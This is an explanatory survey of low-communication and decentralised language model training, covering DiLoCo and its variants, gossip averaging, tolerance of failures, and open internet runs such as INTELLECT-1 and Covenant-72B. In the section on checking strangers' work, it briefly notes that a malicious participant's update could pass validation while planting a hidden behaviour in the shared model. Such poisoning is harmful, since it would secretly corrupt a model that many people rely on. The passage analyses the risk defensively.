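A likely reason is that averaging itself gives the workers a common start. If a fifth of the workers average with a random partner in each round, the squared consensus distance shrinks by about a tenth per round. Averaging alone would reduce the distance to about half a percent of its original value within 100 rounds. Training on different data keeps pushing the replicas apart, and Zhu and colleagues found that they never settled on one set of weights, but by then they are drifting from largely shared weights.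 The paper's theorem does not settle the question, because it assumes that all workers start from identical weights.

So a common start is not strictly necessary if the replicas keep in contact from early on. Networks that train in isolation and merge once at the end still need one, as the run without contact confirms. The workers must also use the same architecture, and the result does not help two organisations that have each finished training their own model. Zhu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their other main network, the image-reading part of the CLIP model, started from the same published weights on every worker.

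Zhu and colleagues give the opposite advice on timing from Kong. With 16 workers on CIFAR-100, they allowed exact averaging in only a tenth or a twentieth of the rounds, and final accuracy was best when those rounds came late in the run. The difference in data probably explains much of the contrast with Kong. With evenly shuffled data, each replica learns the whole task, and early disagreement between replicas does lasting harm. With uneven data, a replica that trains alone specialises in its own few classes, and late averaging restores its ability on the rest. Zhu and colleagues also tested the individual replicas on everyone's data, which penalises specialists.

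### Gossip in a language model run

Both approaches keep some form of exact averaging for the most important moments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research, examines how much exact averaging a language model needs. It starts from DiLoCo, in which workers take many local steps and then combine their changes exactly. All workers must stop during that exchange, and one broken connection can force them to restart it.

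The new method replaces this exchange with two looser ones. As they train, the workers run a background average of the weights they had at the start of the round. At the end of the round, they can also average their latest changes, but they have to wait for this step. Each worker then adds its change to the background average, using an optimizer rule that the example below omits.

Suppose worker A starts a round at 1 and worker B at 3. During the round, A moves to 1.5, B moves to 3.7, and the average of their starting values, 2, arrives in the background. Each worker adds its own change to that average, so A starts the next round at 2.5 and B at 2.7. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, which is the difference between their latest changes. If they also average the changes, both start at 2.6.

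Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on eight workers, each with one GPU. The workers started from the same weights and took 100 local steps per round. The table gives results after 30 billion tokens. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better. Compute use is the share of time the GPUs spend training, which a simulator estimated for two connection speeds.

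| Method | Perplexity | Compute use at 100 megabits/s | Compute use at 200 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact averaging at every step | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Random pairs for both averages | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| Exact background average only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Exact background average, then random pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

If workers average only in the background, none has to wait, provided the exchange finishes within the round. The exchange takes about 90 local steps at 200 megabits a second and about 180 at 100 megabits, which is why the same method reaches only 56% on the slower line. A run of a trillion tokens at 200 megabits a second would take an estimated 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. However, perplexity is slightly higher for the same number of tokens, and the gap widened with 16 workers. Averaging in random pairs works best on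 bad connections, because a missed exchange only weakens that round's averaging.

The paper also derives a limit on disagreement. Let H be the number of local steps, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the shares of squared disagreement that remain after the background average and the end-of-round average. Exact averaging leaves 0 and no averaging leaves 1. The mean squared distance between two workers is then at most

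2γ²σ²H × (1 + ρ₂/(1 − ρ₁)).

Sampling noise adds at most 2γ²σ² to this distance per local step, or 2γ²σ²H per round. If V is the squared distance at the start of a round, the next round starts with at most ρ₁V + ρ₂·2γ²σ²H. Over many rounds, this bound settles at 2γ²σ²H·ρ₂/(1 − ρ₁), and adding the drift within the current round gives 2γ²σ²H[1 + ρ₂/(1 − ρ₁)]. The bracket is 1 for DiLoCo, the special case with no background average. It is 2 for an exact background average alone, and more than 2 when random pairs average both in the background and at the end of the round. Without a background average, disagreement grows without limit unless the averaging at the end of the round is exact. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and workers that move in the same direction on average. Neither assumption holds exactly for a language model, but the measured distances followed the predicted order.

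Distance between weights was a poor warning of unstable training, though, so Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also compared the replicas' predictions for the same text with those of the averaged model. This measure peaked at between 0.2 and 0.5 in stable runs. When they also averaged the optimizer's momentum (its running record of past changes), the measure jumped to 1.13 and the loss spiked. In another test, they applied averages that were five steps out of date, a technique from a variant called Streaming DiLoCo, without that method's other safeguards. The run broke down with the measure at about 3, although the replicas' weights were closer together than in the stable runs. Some of these values exceed 1, the maximum possible under the paper's definition, so they are better read as relative warnings than as a threshold.

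Having random pairs of workers pause to average their latest changes brought the prediction measure for the momentum run back down to 0.25. The measure was most sensitive to the weights that turn tokens into numbers and back, followed by the early layers. Pausing to average only these weights, 43% of the total, kept the measure at 0.22 and raised compute use to 82% at 200 megabits a second. For eight workers and 100 local steps, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues recommend plain DiLoCo on connections of 2 gigabits a second or more, and the background average alone below 100 megabits.

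## Training across distant data centres with DiLoCo

Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), the method behind the Pluralis experiments, to train one language model in several data centres at once. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapts federated averaging, which McMahan's group had designed for phones, to a handful of large clusters. Each worker is a whole cluster with fast internal links, and only the links between clusters are slow.

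### One round of training

A round of DiLoCo has five steps:

1. Every worker loads the same weights. In the first round these can be random numbers or a partly trained model.
2. Each worker trains its replica alone for H local steps on its own share of the data. Its optimizer is AdamW, a standard choice for language models.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the weights it had at the start of the round. The difference is its outer gradient.
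4. The workers average their outer gradients. A second rule, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the weights from the start of the round.
5. Every worker replaces its replica with the result, and the next round begins.

Suppose a weight starts at 10, and local steps take it to 8 on one worker and 6 on the other. The outer gradients are 2 and 4, with a mean of 3. Federated averaging would subtract 3 to get 7, the average of 8 and 6. DiLoCo first multiplies the mean by an outer learning rate. With a rate of 0.7, it subtracts 2.1, and both workers start the next round from 7.9.

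That example leaves out momentum, which keeps DiLoCo's outer optimizer moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. In the simplest form of momentum, the optimizer keeps a running total, which it multiplies by 0.9 each round before adding the new mean. If the mean is 3 in the first round and 1 in the second, the total becomes 0.9 × 3 + 1 = 3.7, and the weight moves by 0.7 × 3.7 = 2.59 instead of 0.7. DiLoCo uses a variant, Nesterov momentum, that also takes part of the next step in advance. Plain averaging did poorly when Douillard and colleagues tried it in place of momentum.

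The main DiLoCo test used a model with 150 million weights, first trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued from that checkpoint for 128 rounds of 500 local steps. Data parallelism would have needed 64,000 exchanges for the same number of steps, instead of 128.

| Training after the shared checkpoint | Data used | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
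| Eight workers, data parallelism | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo performed better than data parallelism on the same amount of data, with 500 times less communication between workers. Douillard and colleagues sorted the training set into clusters so that each worker had text on different subjects, but an evenly shuffled split gave nearly the same final perplexity (15.08). Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

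Starting from random weights, rather than from weights trained for 24,000 shared steps, raised perplexity by about 0.1. Like federated averaging, DiLoCo can therefore work without the shared training that Frankle's image classifiers needed.

### What each extra worker costs

In the 2023 tests, each worker brought its own data, so larger groups had an advantage because they trained on more data. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) instead trained each model on 20 tokens per weight, regardless of the number of workers. The workers synchronised every 30 steps. They tuned the learning rates and batch size for every model up to 2.4 billion weights, then extrapolated the settings for two larger models. The table gives the loss under data parallelism and the change in loss with DiLoCo.

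| Weights | Loss, data parallelism | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results let us convert a gap in loss into wasted computing. Under data parallelism, loss is roughly proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.095. Eight DiLoCo workers training a model of 2.4 billion weights end with a loss 1.1% higher than data parallelism, which could reach that same loss with a model about 11% smaller. The smaller model would also need 11% fewer tokens, so its run would take about 20% less computing, and by this measure the eight workers waste that share of their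 computing. For four workers at 10 billion weights, the waste is about 6%.

The table slightly understates how much splitting a run harms training, because DiLoCo's outer optimizer is an improvement in itself and offsets part of the harm. A single worker with an outer optimizer did better than ordinary training at every model size, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion weights. Eight workers did 1.5% worse than that single worker.

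The trend with size is also less certain than the fitted curves suggest. The curves predicted that four workers would match data parallelism at around 4 billion weights and be slightly ahead at 10 billion, but in actual runs they were 0.2% and 0.3% behind. The extrapolated settings may explain some of this gap. With two workers, DiLoCo did beat data parallelism above a few billion weights, as predicted.

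Charles and colleagues also found that the best outer learning rate depends on the number of workers and local steps but hardly on the size of the model. A company can therefore choose the rate on a small model, which takes less compute. Larger models lost less performance when they synchronised rarely. In a simulation of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, data parallelism needed 324 gigabits a second between sites to keep the chips computing half the time. DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 4.3 gigabits a second.

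### Sending the update in pieces

DiLoCo sends little data on average, but it sends it all at once. Workers that synchronise every 100 steps still exchange an update as large as the model and wait for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the exchange out over time.

Streaming DiLoCo cuts the model into fragments of three layers and synchronises each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and 100 local steps, for example, the first fragment synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the largest burst of traffic is an eighth of what it would be if the whole model synchronised at once.

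The workers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the shared version arrives, each worker's own copy has changed, so the two have to be reconciled. If a worker has reached 7.5 on some weight and the shared version has 7.9, the worker can average them to get 7.7. It can also take the 7.9 and lose its last few steps on that fragment. Loss rose by less than 0.2% when an exchange overlapped with up to ten local steps. Overlapping more than five steps saved little more time, so Douillard and colleagues recommend five as the limit.

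Finally, the workers send each number in the outer gradient with 4 bits. Exchanging 100 times less often, and with 4 bits instead of 16, cuts traffic by a factor of 400. In the largest test of the complete method, two workers trained a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens. They exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for data parallelism, and both methods ended with a loss of 2.45. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, the run would take an estimated 8.75 hours instead of 1,097.

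Dividing the model into fragments may also help keep training stable. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tried late averages without fragments, and the run broke down after about 900 steps. A run with 30 local steps instead of 100, and with the Streaming paper's outer learning rate, broke down after about 500. They conclude that dividing the model is crucial for coping with late updates.

If the exchange takes longer than a few training steps, workers can keep training for a whole round while it runs, but then the update they apply is a round old. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts to deal with this. One applied the late update as it was, which hurt training. The other had each worker replace its own contribution to the late update with its newest one, which gave every worker a slightly different update and let the replicas drift apart.

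LACCO keeps two versions of the model, and the workers train from them in turn. In an example with no momentum and an outer learning rate of 1, a weight is 10 in the first version and 9 in the second. The workers have just trained from 9, and their mean decrease, 2, is in transit while they train from 10. When the 2 arrives, they subtract it from 10, which makes the second version 8, and they start training from there. Meanwhile, their mean decrease from 10, which is 3, is in transit. When the 3 arrives, the first version becomes 10 − (3 + 2)/2 = 7.5.

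Every worker applies the same numbers, so they all start each stage from identical weights, and nobody has to wait if the exchange takes no longer than a stage. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues call the method free of staleness because it never uses a change from an earlier round. Some changes do come from a slightly different version of the weights than the one they update, as with the 2 that came from 9 and went into 10. In tests with up to 500 million weights and 16 workers, LACCO had the lowest loss of the methods that overlap communication with training. Every worker must still take part in every exchange, and Kopyshevskiy and colleagues leave failures and slow workers to future research.

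### Training on without the missing workers

One broken cluster can stall training with DiLoCo, Streaming DiLoCo or LACCO, because all the workers must finish a round before any can start the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removes this shared wait.

Their system has a central program, the synchroniser, that holds the official version of the weights. It only averages and updates numbers, so it runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. The workers train without waiting for it or for each other. In the experiments, the model has 24 fragments and each fragment synchronises once every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser does the following:

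1. It waits until a minimum number of workers, the quorum, have reported their progress. In most of the experiments the quorum is one.
2. It holds on a little longer for others if there is time to spare. This is the grace window.
3. It collects the fragment from every worker that has reported, and leaves out the rest.
4. It combines the copies, giving more influence to workers that have done more, and applies the outer optimizer.
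5. It sends the new fragment to all the workers. Each worker overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be idle. An exchange may overlap with two training steps. If each step takes one second, the quorum forms after 0.3 seconds and the synchronisation takes 0.7 seconds, then one of the two seconds is spare. The synchroniser can use most of that second to wait for latecomers without delaying anyone.

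A worker's influence is its number of tokens since the last update of the fragment, multiplied by its tokens per step. Here are three workers as an example:

| Worker | Steps | Tokens | Tokens × tokens per step | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 24 | 240,000 | 2.4 billion | 57% |
| Half as fast | 12 | 120,000 | 1.2 billion | 29% |
| Has lost half its chips | 24 | 120,000 | 0.6 billion | 14% |

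The last two workers processed the same number of tokens, but the slow one used twice as many per step. This made its gradients less noisy, so the formula treats its work as more reliable.

The team also changed how the synchroniser averages. They found that the outer gradients of different workers are almost at right angles to each other. If M workers each move a distance R in perpendicular directions, the average of their moves has a length of only R/√M, or about a third of R for eight workers. Changing the number of workers would then require a new outer learning rate. The team therefore averaged the lengths and the directions separately, so that the combined move is about as long as a typical worker's. With 16 workers and a model of 2 billion weights, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. They kept plain averaging for the table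 that turns tokens into numbers, where the outer gradients were often not at right angles.

### How a worker rejoins

After a short interruption, a worker continues from its slightly old weights. The synchroniser replaces them one fragment at a time, finishing after a full cycle of 24 steps.

After a long failure, or when a new cluster joins, a worker has no usable copy of the model and must get one from a healthy worker. The official version changes at every step while the copy is in transit, so the worker first connects to the synchroniser and waits for a fragment, which carries a stamp showing how far training has got. It sends this stamp to a healthy worker with a request for a copy. The healthy worker trains until it has seen the same stamp, then sends its weights and optimizer state. Meanwhile, the worker that asked for the copy stores all the fragments that arrive during the transfer,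 and it applies them afterwards. No update can be missing, because the copy is at least as recent as the stamp. The transfer may take at most 24 synchroniser steps, which keeps the worker's weights within the limit on how old any other worker's can be.

Data parallelism can also admit new machines during a run, but the others have to stop while the newcomer receives the current weights and optimizer records, which together are three times the size of the model. The team compared the two approaches on clusters that are free only some of the time, keeping the total computing the same. When extra clusters quadrupled the number of workers for half of the computing, training time fell to 62% with Decoupled DiLoCo and to 80% with data parallelism. When they only doubled the number of workers, training time was 75% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 102% with data parallelism, so the extra machines did not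 speed up data parallelism. The scores were about the same in every case.

### Failures at a simulated 1.2 million chips

The team tested the system at failure rates that none of their clusters could produce. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so with 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. A simulator used this assumption to generate a schedule of which workers drop out and when. The team then followed that schedule while training a real model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using thousands of chips instead of a million.

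| | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Data parallelism, 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight workers, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight workers, 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

Useful time is the share of the cluster's time that goes into training steps in the simulator. Each score is a trained model's average over seven tests. The scores differ by about a point at most, and a run with failures has the highest image score, so the differences look like chance.

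This comparison uses the better form of data parallelism, in which the remaining machines regroup after a failure and continue without the broken ones. Without regrouping, useful time falls to 27%. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Douillard, 2026), compares that 27% with Decoupled DiLoCo's 88%, which makes the advantage look larger than it is against data parallelism with regrouping.

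The Decoupled DiLoCo team offer a rule of thumb that M workers achieve the same share of useful time as a single worker with M times fewer chips. Eight workers sharing 1.2 million chips reach 88%, as does one worker with 150,000. Splitting the cluster among sixteen workers raises this to 93% but lowers quality somewhat. In a run without failures, a model with 2 billion weights scored 33.6 on image tests with 16 workers and 37.6 with eight. The team expect larger models and longer training to reduce that loss, which would fit the trend that Charles and colleagues found.

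### The price of loose agreement

To measure the benefit of the quorum and the grace window, the team trained a model with 2 billion weights on 26 billion tokens. Four of the eight workers used one generation of Google's chips and four used another, and the slowest worker was 18% behind the fastest. The team also added 10% artificial variation in speed.

| Rule for the synchroniser | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
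|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one worker | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one worker, then use the grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for all eight workers wasted 16% of the time. Waiting for only one avoided this but lowered the text score by 3 points and the image score by nearly a third. The workers finished their steps at different moments, so usually only one copy of the fragment was ready when the synchroniser updated it. The synchroniser therefore made many small updates, each based on a single worker's data, and each update overwrote the fragment on all eight workers. With the grace window, most copies arrived in time for the same update.

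The gain of 0.9 on text over full waiting is too small to mean anything, since changing only the way the team cut this model into fragments moved text scores between 54.4 and 55.4 and image scores between 35.5 and 37.6. The fall to 25.7 is far larger than this variation. A run can evidently do without any particular worker at a given moment, but each update still has to combine the work of several. However, the test used only a fortieth of the data in the failure experiment, and the team report that DiLoCo tends to be weaker at low token budgets.

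### How good the connection has to be

The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight workers across the United States, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can provide. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight workers in one place, while data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten to twenty times slower. The Decoupled DiLoCo team call that comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning to use data parallelism for such a run would reserve much more bandwidth.

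In one experiment, workers compressed their updates while training a model with 2 billion weights under heavy simulated failures. Using four bits per number instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, while two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%.

Engineers normally design long-distance fibre to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites exchanging DiLoCo updates over such a link to find how much of that reliability training needs. A toy network with 22,000 weights needed about 5 bits per number, and each site could miss about 2% of the rounds. Over 1,000 km, sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 triples the update rate, from 52 to 158 billion numbers a second on one wavelength (one of the many colours of light that share a fibre). Designing the link for 2% downtime instead of 0.001% adds only another 6%.

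At those rates, sending an update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 13 seconds at 16 bits per parameter and 4 seconds at 5 bits. Charles and colleagues estimate that one training step of such a model takes 20 seconds, so a round of 100 local steps lasts more than half an hour. Fibre capacity is therefore hardly an obstacle to DiLoCo for a company that controls even one wavelength.

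Small errors can still do damage if the sites stop agreeing on the weights. In Reddy's format, 32 numbers share one scale factor. Wrong bits in the individual numbers acted like ordinary noise, but one wrong bit per million in the scale factors was enough to wreck a language model's training. Rounding caused a slower failure when the hub applied its exact update while the sites applied a version rounded to 4 bits. Their weights gradually separated, and the loss in the toy task was 1.8% too high after 40 rounds and 86% too high after 640. The excess loss at 640 rounds disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update that it sent to the sites.

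The evidence on language models is limited. Reddy trained one with 70 million weights for at most 340 rounds, and even 1 bit per number did no harm. The same 1-bit code failed on the toy task when training ran to the end, and Reddy does not establish how much precision a language model needs late in training. The Decoupled DiLoCo compression test suggests between 2 and 4 bits, though it used a different number format.

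### Whether the model can still learn afterwards

After this kind of training, a language model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it on conversations and worked examples. A model could match another's loss and still respond worse to fine-tuning.

In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) used eight GPUs to train the 550-million-weight model from nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage from raw text to a working chatbot. They trained one version with data parallelism throughout, one with DiLoCo throughout, and one with DiLoCo for the first stage and data parallelism for all the fine-tuning. The data-parallel model correctly answered 33.0% of the questions in MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test. The DiLoCo model scored 24.7% and the mixed one 24.5%, no better than guessing. Acker and colleagues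 conclude that DiLoCo irreversibly damages the model's internal representations, because the replicas' ways of encoding text drift apart during local steps.

In April 2026, Decoupled DiLoCo responded with its own test, which applied the same fine-tuning to three of the paper's 5-billion-weight models.

| Training before fine-tuning | Knowledge | Many languages | School maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
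| Data parallelism | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The team interprets the results as showing that DiLoCo does no harm, and the table mostly supports this. Both DiLoCo models were about 3 points worse on knowledge, though, and they differed by nearly 7 points in maths. With only one model per row, gaps of a few points in either direction are weak evidence of a real difference. Neither DiLoCo model fell to the level of guessing.

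The two results are easier to reconcile if the nanochat model was already worse before fine-tuning. It scored 0.179 on a set of general language tests, against 0.207 for the ordinary model, and its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. In the scaling study, a model of the same size with eight workers had a loss only 0.045 higher than under data parallelism. Acker and colleagues used 100 local steps instead of 30, a different pair of inner optimizers, and different texts, but a gap more than three times as large still suggests that their version of DiLoCo was poorly tuned.

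Acker and colleagues suspect that the higher loss held back the later stages. They would have needed a data-parallel model stopped at the same loss to tell whether their model was weaker overall or had damaged representations. Without that comparison, the claim of irreversible damage goes beyond the evidence. Their mixed run does support a more modest conclusion, shared by the Decoupled DiLoCo team, that fine-tuning does not make up for quality a model failed to gain earlier. This matters most for small models trained with many workers, where DiLoCo loses the most quality.

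### What all the workers still share

The workers can run on different chips at different speeds, but none of these methods lets a worker use a different architecture.

They also share one starting point, and a cluster that joins halfway has to copy a healthy worker before it contributes anything.

In the original DiLoCo, every worker computes the same new weights from the same average, so no central program is necessary. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchroniser holds the official version of the weights. The team tried letting workers keep part of their own progress when a fragment arrived, which had helped in the Streaming experiments with two workers and long delays. With more workers, completely overwriting their copy gave the best results, because each worker contributes only a small part of the total progress.

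Finally, Google owned all the machines in its runs, and the design relies on that. The synchroniser sets each worker's influence according to how many tokens the worker reports having processed, so among strangers, a participant could gain influence by overstating its count. The quorum and the grace window protect a run against slow or absent machines, but not against a worker that sends false updates on time.

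## Open training runs over the internet

Several start-ups train language models over the internet on machines that belong to many other people. Participants come and go during a run, and some may send worthless updates, either by accident or to collect a reward for work they have not done.

| Run | Organiser | When | Weights | Tokens | Outside participants | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
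| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 approved contributors, up to 14 machines at once | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Node-0 | Pluralis Research | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 303 active participants | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 in each round | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 176 people or groups, up to about 60 machines at once | 3.1 × 10²² |

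The compute figures assume six arithmetic operations per weight per token, except for Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis measured the total.

### Whole copies and rare exchanges

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both use versions of DiLoCo, so each participant holds a full copy of the model. Each INTELLECT-1 participant supplied at least one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs. The machine took 100 local steps, which lasted 38 minutes, then exchanged its update with the others, rounding each number to 8 bits. This cut traffic by a factor of 400 compared with sending 32-bit numbers at every step.

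*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives a median synchronisation time of 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia. The chips therefore spent 96% of their time training in the US-only setup and 83% in the global one. Connection speeds changed without warning, so a background program kept measuring them and rearranged the ring of machines to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

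Covenant AI's model was seven times larger and its participants synchronised more often, after every 30 local steps, so they compressed their updates much more. Each participant cut its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. The participant stored what it left out and added 95% of it to its next update, so a small change that kept recurring eventually grew large enough to send.

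*Covenant-72B* reports an average of 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of training, on connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, and a participant downloads up to 20 of them, which would take more than ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits were 500 and 110 megabytes a second, but those are data-centre speeds. The participants were not home users in any case, since each needed at least eight B200s, a newer and more powerful NVIDIA chip.

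### Joining late and staying on the same version

A machine that joined INTELLECT-1 copied the weights and the optimizer state from a machine already in the run, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues first let the other machines continue training during the transfer. The new machine did not train in that round and contributed an update of zero at the end. Training remained stable, but the loss on new machines rose briefly in their first steps. New machines joined only every few days, so the team decided to pause the whole run for each transfer instead.

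All the machines in the run finished each round together and applied the same averaged update, so it was clear which version of the model was current. Each machine sent a signal to a shared record every two seconds, and the system removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. The run could continue after losing one or two machines, but when four of the twelve disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

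In the Covenant-72B run, participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage instead of passing them around a ring of machines. A program called the validator chose up to 20 of these updates. Every participant then downloaded the chosen updates and applied them to the weights from the start of the round, so the validator's choice determined the current version of the model.

In *Covenant-72B*, the validator checked that each participant's replica matched the main model, though the paper's main text does not describe how newcomers obtained the weights. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates and about 17 of those updates counted. Covenant AI set the rewards so that there were usually a few more participants than places, so a spare could step in when somebody left.

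### Checking the work of strangers

Prime Intellect approved its participants in advance, and the safeguards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe deal with crashes and bad connections. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware take part and rewarded them through Bittensor, a blockchain-based network. This gave participants a reason to cheat by submitting random numbers, which take much less computation to produce than a real update.

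The validator used a method called Gauntlet, which tests whether an update improves the model. It measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update, and measures the loss again. In the one-weight network with w = 1, x = 2 and a correct answer of 6, the loss is 16. An honest update to w = 1.8 reduces it to 5.76, for a score of 10.24. A random update to w = 0.9 raises it to 17.64 and scores −1.64.

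Testing every update this way would take a lot of computation, so the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking, as rating systems do for players of competitive games. It makes less demanding checks on everyone, such as whether they are online.

A participant could also copy someone else's update. To detect this, the validator assigns each participant specific text to train on, then compares how much the update improves the model on that text and on other text. An honest update should help more on the assigned text, so a participant whose update helps more on the other text gets a negative score. The validator also rescales the updates it accepts to a typical size, so nobody can dominate the average by sending a very large one.

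These tests measure whether an update is useful, but a malicious update could pass by lowering the loss on ordinary text while also teaching the model a hidden behaviour that the sample does not reveal. The tests also give whoever runs the validator a good deal of power, because the validator determines whose work enters the shared model.

### Giving each participant only part of the model

DiLoCo requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues that this rules out people without large clusters, and that a network of small participants has to divide the model among them, which is called model parallelism. Pluralis uses a form called pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes their output, the activations, to the next stage.

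Take a network with two weights, y = b × (a × x), where worker A holds a = 1 and worker B holds b = 1. For x = 2 and a correct answer of 6, training takes four steps:

1. A computes 1 × 2 and sends the activation, 2, to B.
2. B computes the prediction, 1 × 2 = 2, and the loss, 16. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 6) = −8 as the prediction rises.
3. B's gradient is −8 times the activation, or −16. B also sends A the rate at which the loss changes with the activation, −8 × b = −8.
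4. A's gradient is −8 × x = −16.

Each worker can now update its own weights without having seen the other's. Neither has a working model on its own, because A's output is useless without B and B needs A's output to start.

The parts also have to belong to the same model. If one training run ends with a = 1 and b = 3, and another ends with a = 3 and b = 1, both networks correctly multiply x by 3. But a network that combines A from the first run with B from the second multiplies x by 1, and the opposite combination multiplies it by 9.

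Small differences in version do less harm, but they still matter. In Pluralis's system, several workers hold replicas of the same stage, and the replicas' weights drift slightly apart between averages. To save memory, a worker discards its intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them when the gradient comes back. If another replica does the recomputing, it uses slightly different weights, so its gradient doesn't match the original forward pass. *Agora* describes Pluralis's test of this on a model with a billion weights. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher when any replica could handle the backward pass than when the worker that had done the forward pass handled it. Pluralis now always tries to use the same worker for both.

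A mixture of experts is a network with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, that uses only some of them for each input. Epoch AI cites SPES, a protocol by Zhang and colleagues that divides the network by placing different experts on different machines, which can then synchronise each expert separately.

### Why larger models are easier to split

In pipeline parallelism, workers send each other data for every piece of text, not just once per round. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion weights that represents each token by 4,096 numbers between layers. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the activations take up 67 megabytes. Sending them once at 100 megabits a second takes about five seconds, so if each of the 32 layers were on a different machine, sending the activations for one forward pass would take almost three minutes.

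In Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, the surprising finding is that larger models can need less communication relative to their computing. Let d be the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token between layers. A stage sends d numbers per token. Its layers consist mainly of matrices whose sides grow with d, and *Agora* puts the total at about 12d² weights per layer. With one multiplication per weight, a stage of L layers does

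12Ld² ÷ d = 12Ld

multiplications for each number it sends. For a stage of four layers this is about 98,000 at a width of 2,048 and 246,000 at a width of 5,120. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing. A worker with the same chip therefore takes four times as long over each piece of text and needs only half the bandwidth to keep up. Epoch AI calls this the square-cube law, a name borrowed from geometry, where an object's volume grows faster than its surface.

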